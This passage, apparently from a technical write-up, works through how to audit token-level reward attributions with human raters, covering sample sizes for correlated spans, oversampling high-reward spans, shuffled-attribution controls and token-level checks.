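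Spans from one response also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten from separate responses. With a correlation of 0.05 between spans, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large. The 1,050 spans become about 1,520, or ten from each of 152 responses, plus 1,520 control spans. If reading a response takes three minutes and each verdict takes ten seconds, one rater needs about 16 hours, so three raters could each judge the full sample in two working days. Testing for an error rate of 5% is therefore feasible, but testing for 1% probably is not.

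If the auditor samples at random, only about one of the ten spans will be among the ten with the largest rewards, which affect training most. The auditor could draw half the sample from those ten and weight the results to compensate, but estimating the overall error rate as precisely would then take about 64% more verdicts. Sampling only large rewards would miss errors in the text that received no penalty.

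Because the raters' verdicts describe the text rather than the rewards, the auditor can reuse them to score a shuffled attribution, a reversed one or a competing method without any more work from the raters. If the real rewards match the verdicts no more often than the shuffled ones do, the method has failed, whatever its estimated error rate.

Rating whole spans also hides mistakes in individual token rewards. In the RED example, "wrote it in 1918" has a total reward of −1.8, and a rater would agree that the span makes the answer worse. But the total doesn't show whether the penalty fell on "in" or on the year. To check, the auditor could take a subsample of spans and either highlight one token at a time and ask the same question, or replace single tokens and rescore. Even an error rate of 1% per token would leave about ten wrong token rewards in a 1,000-token response.
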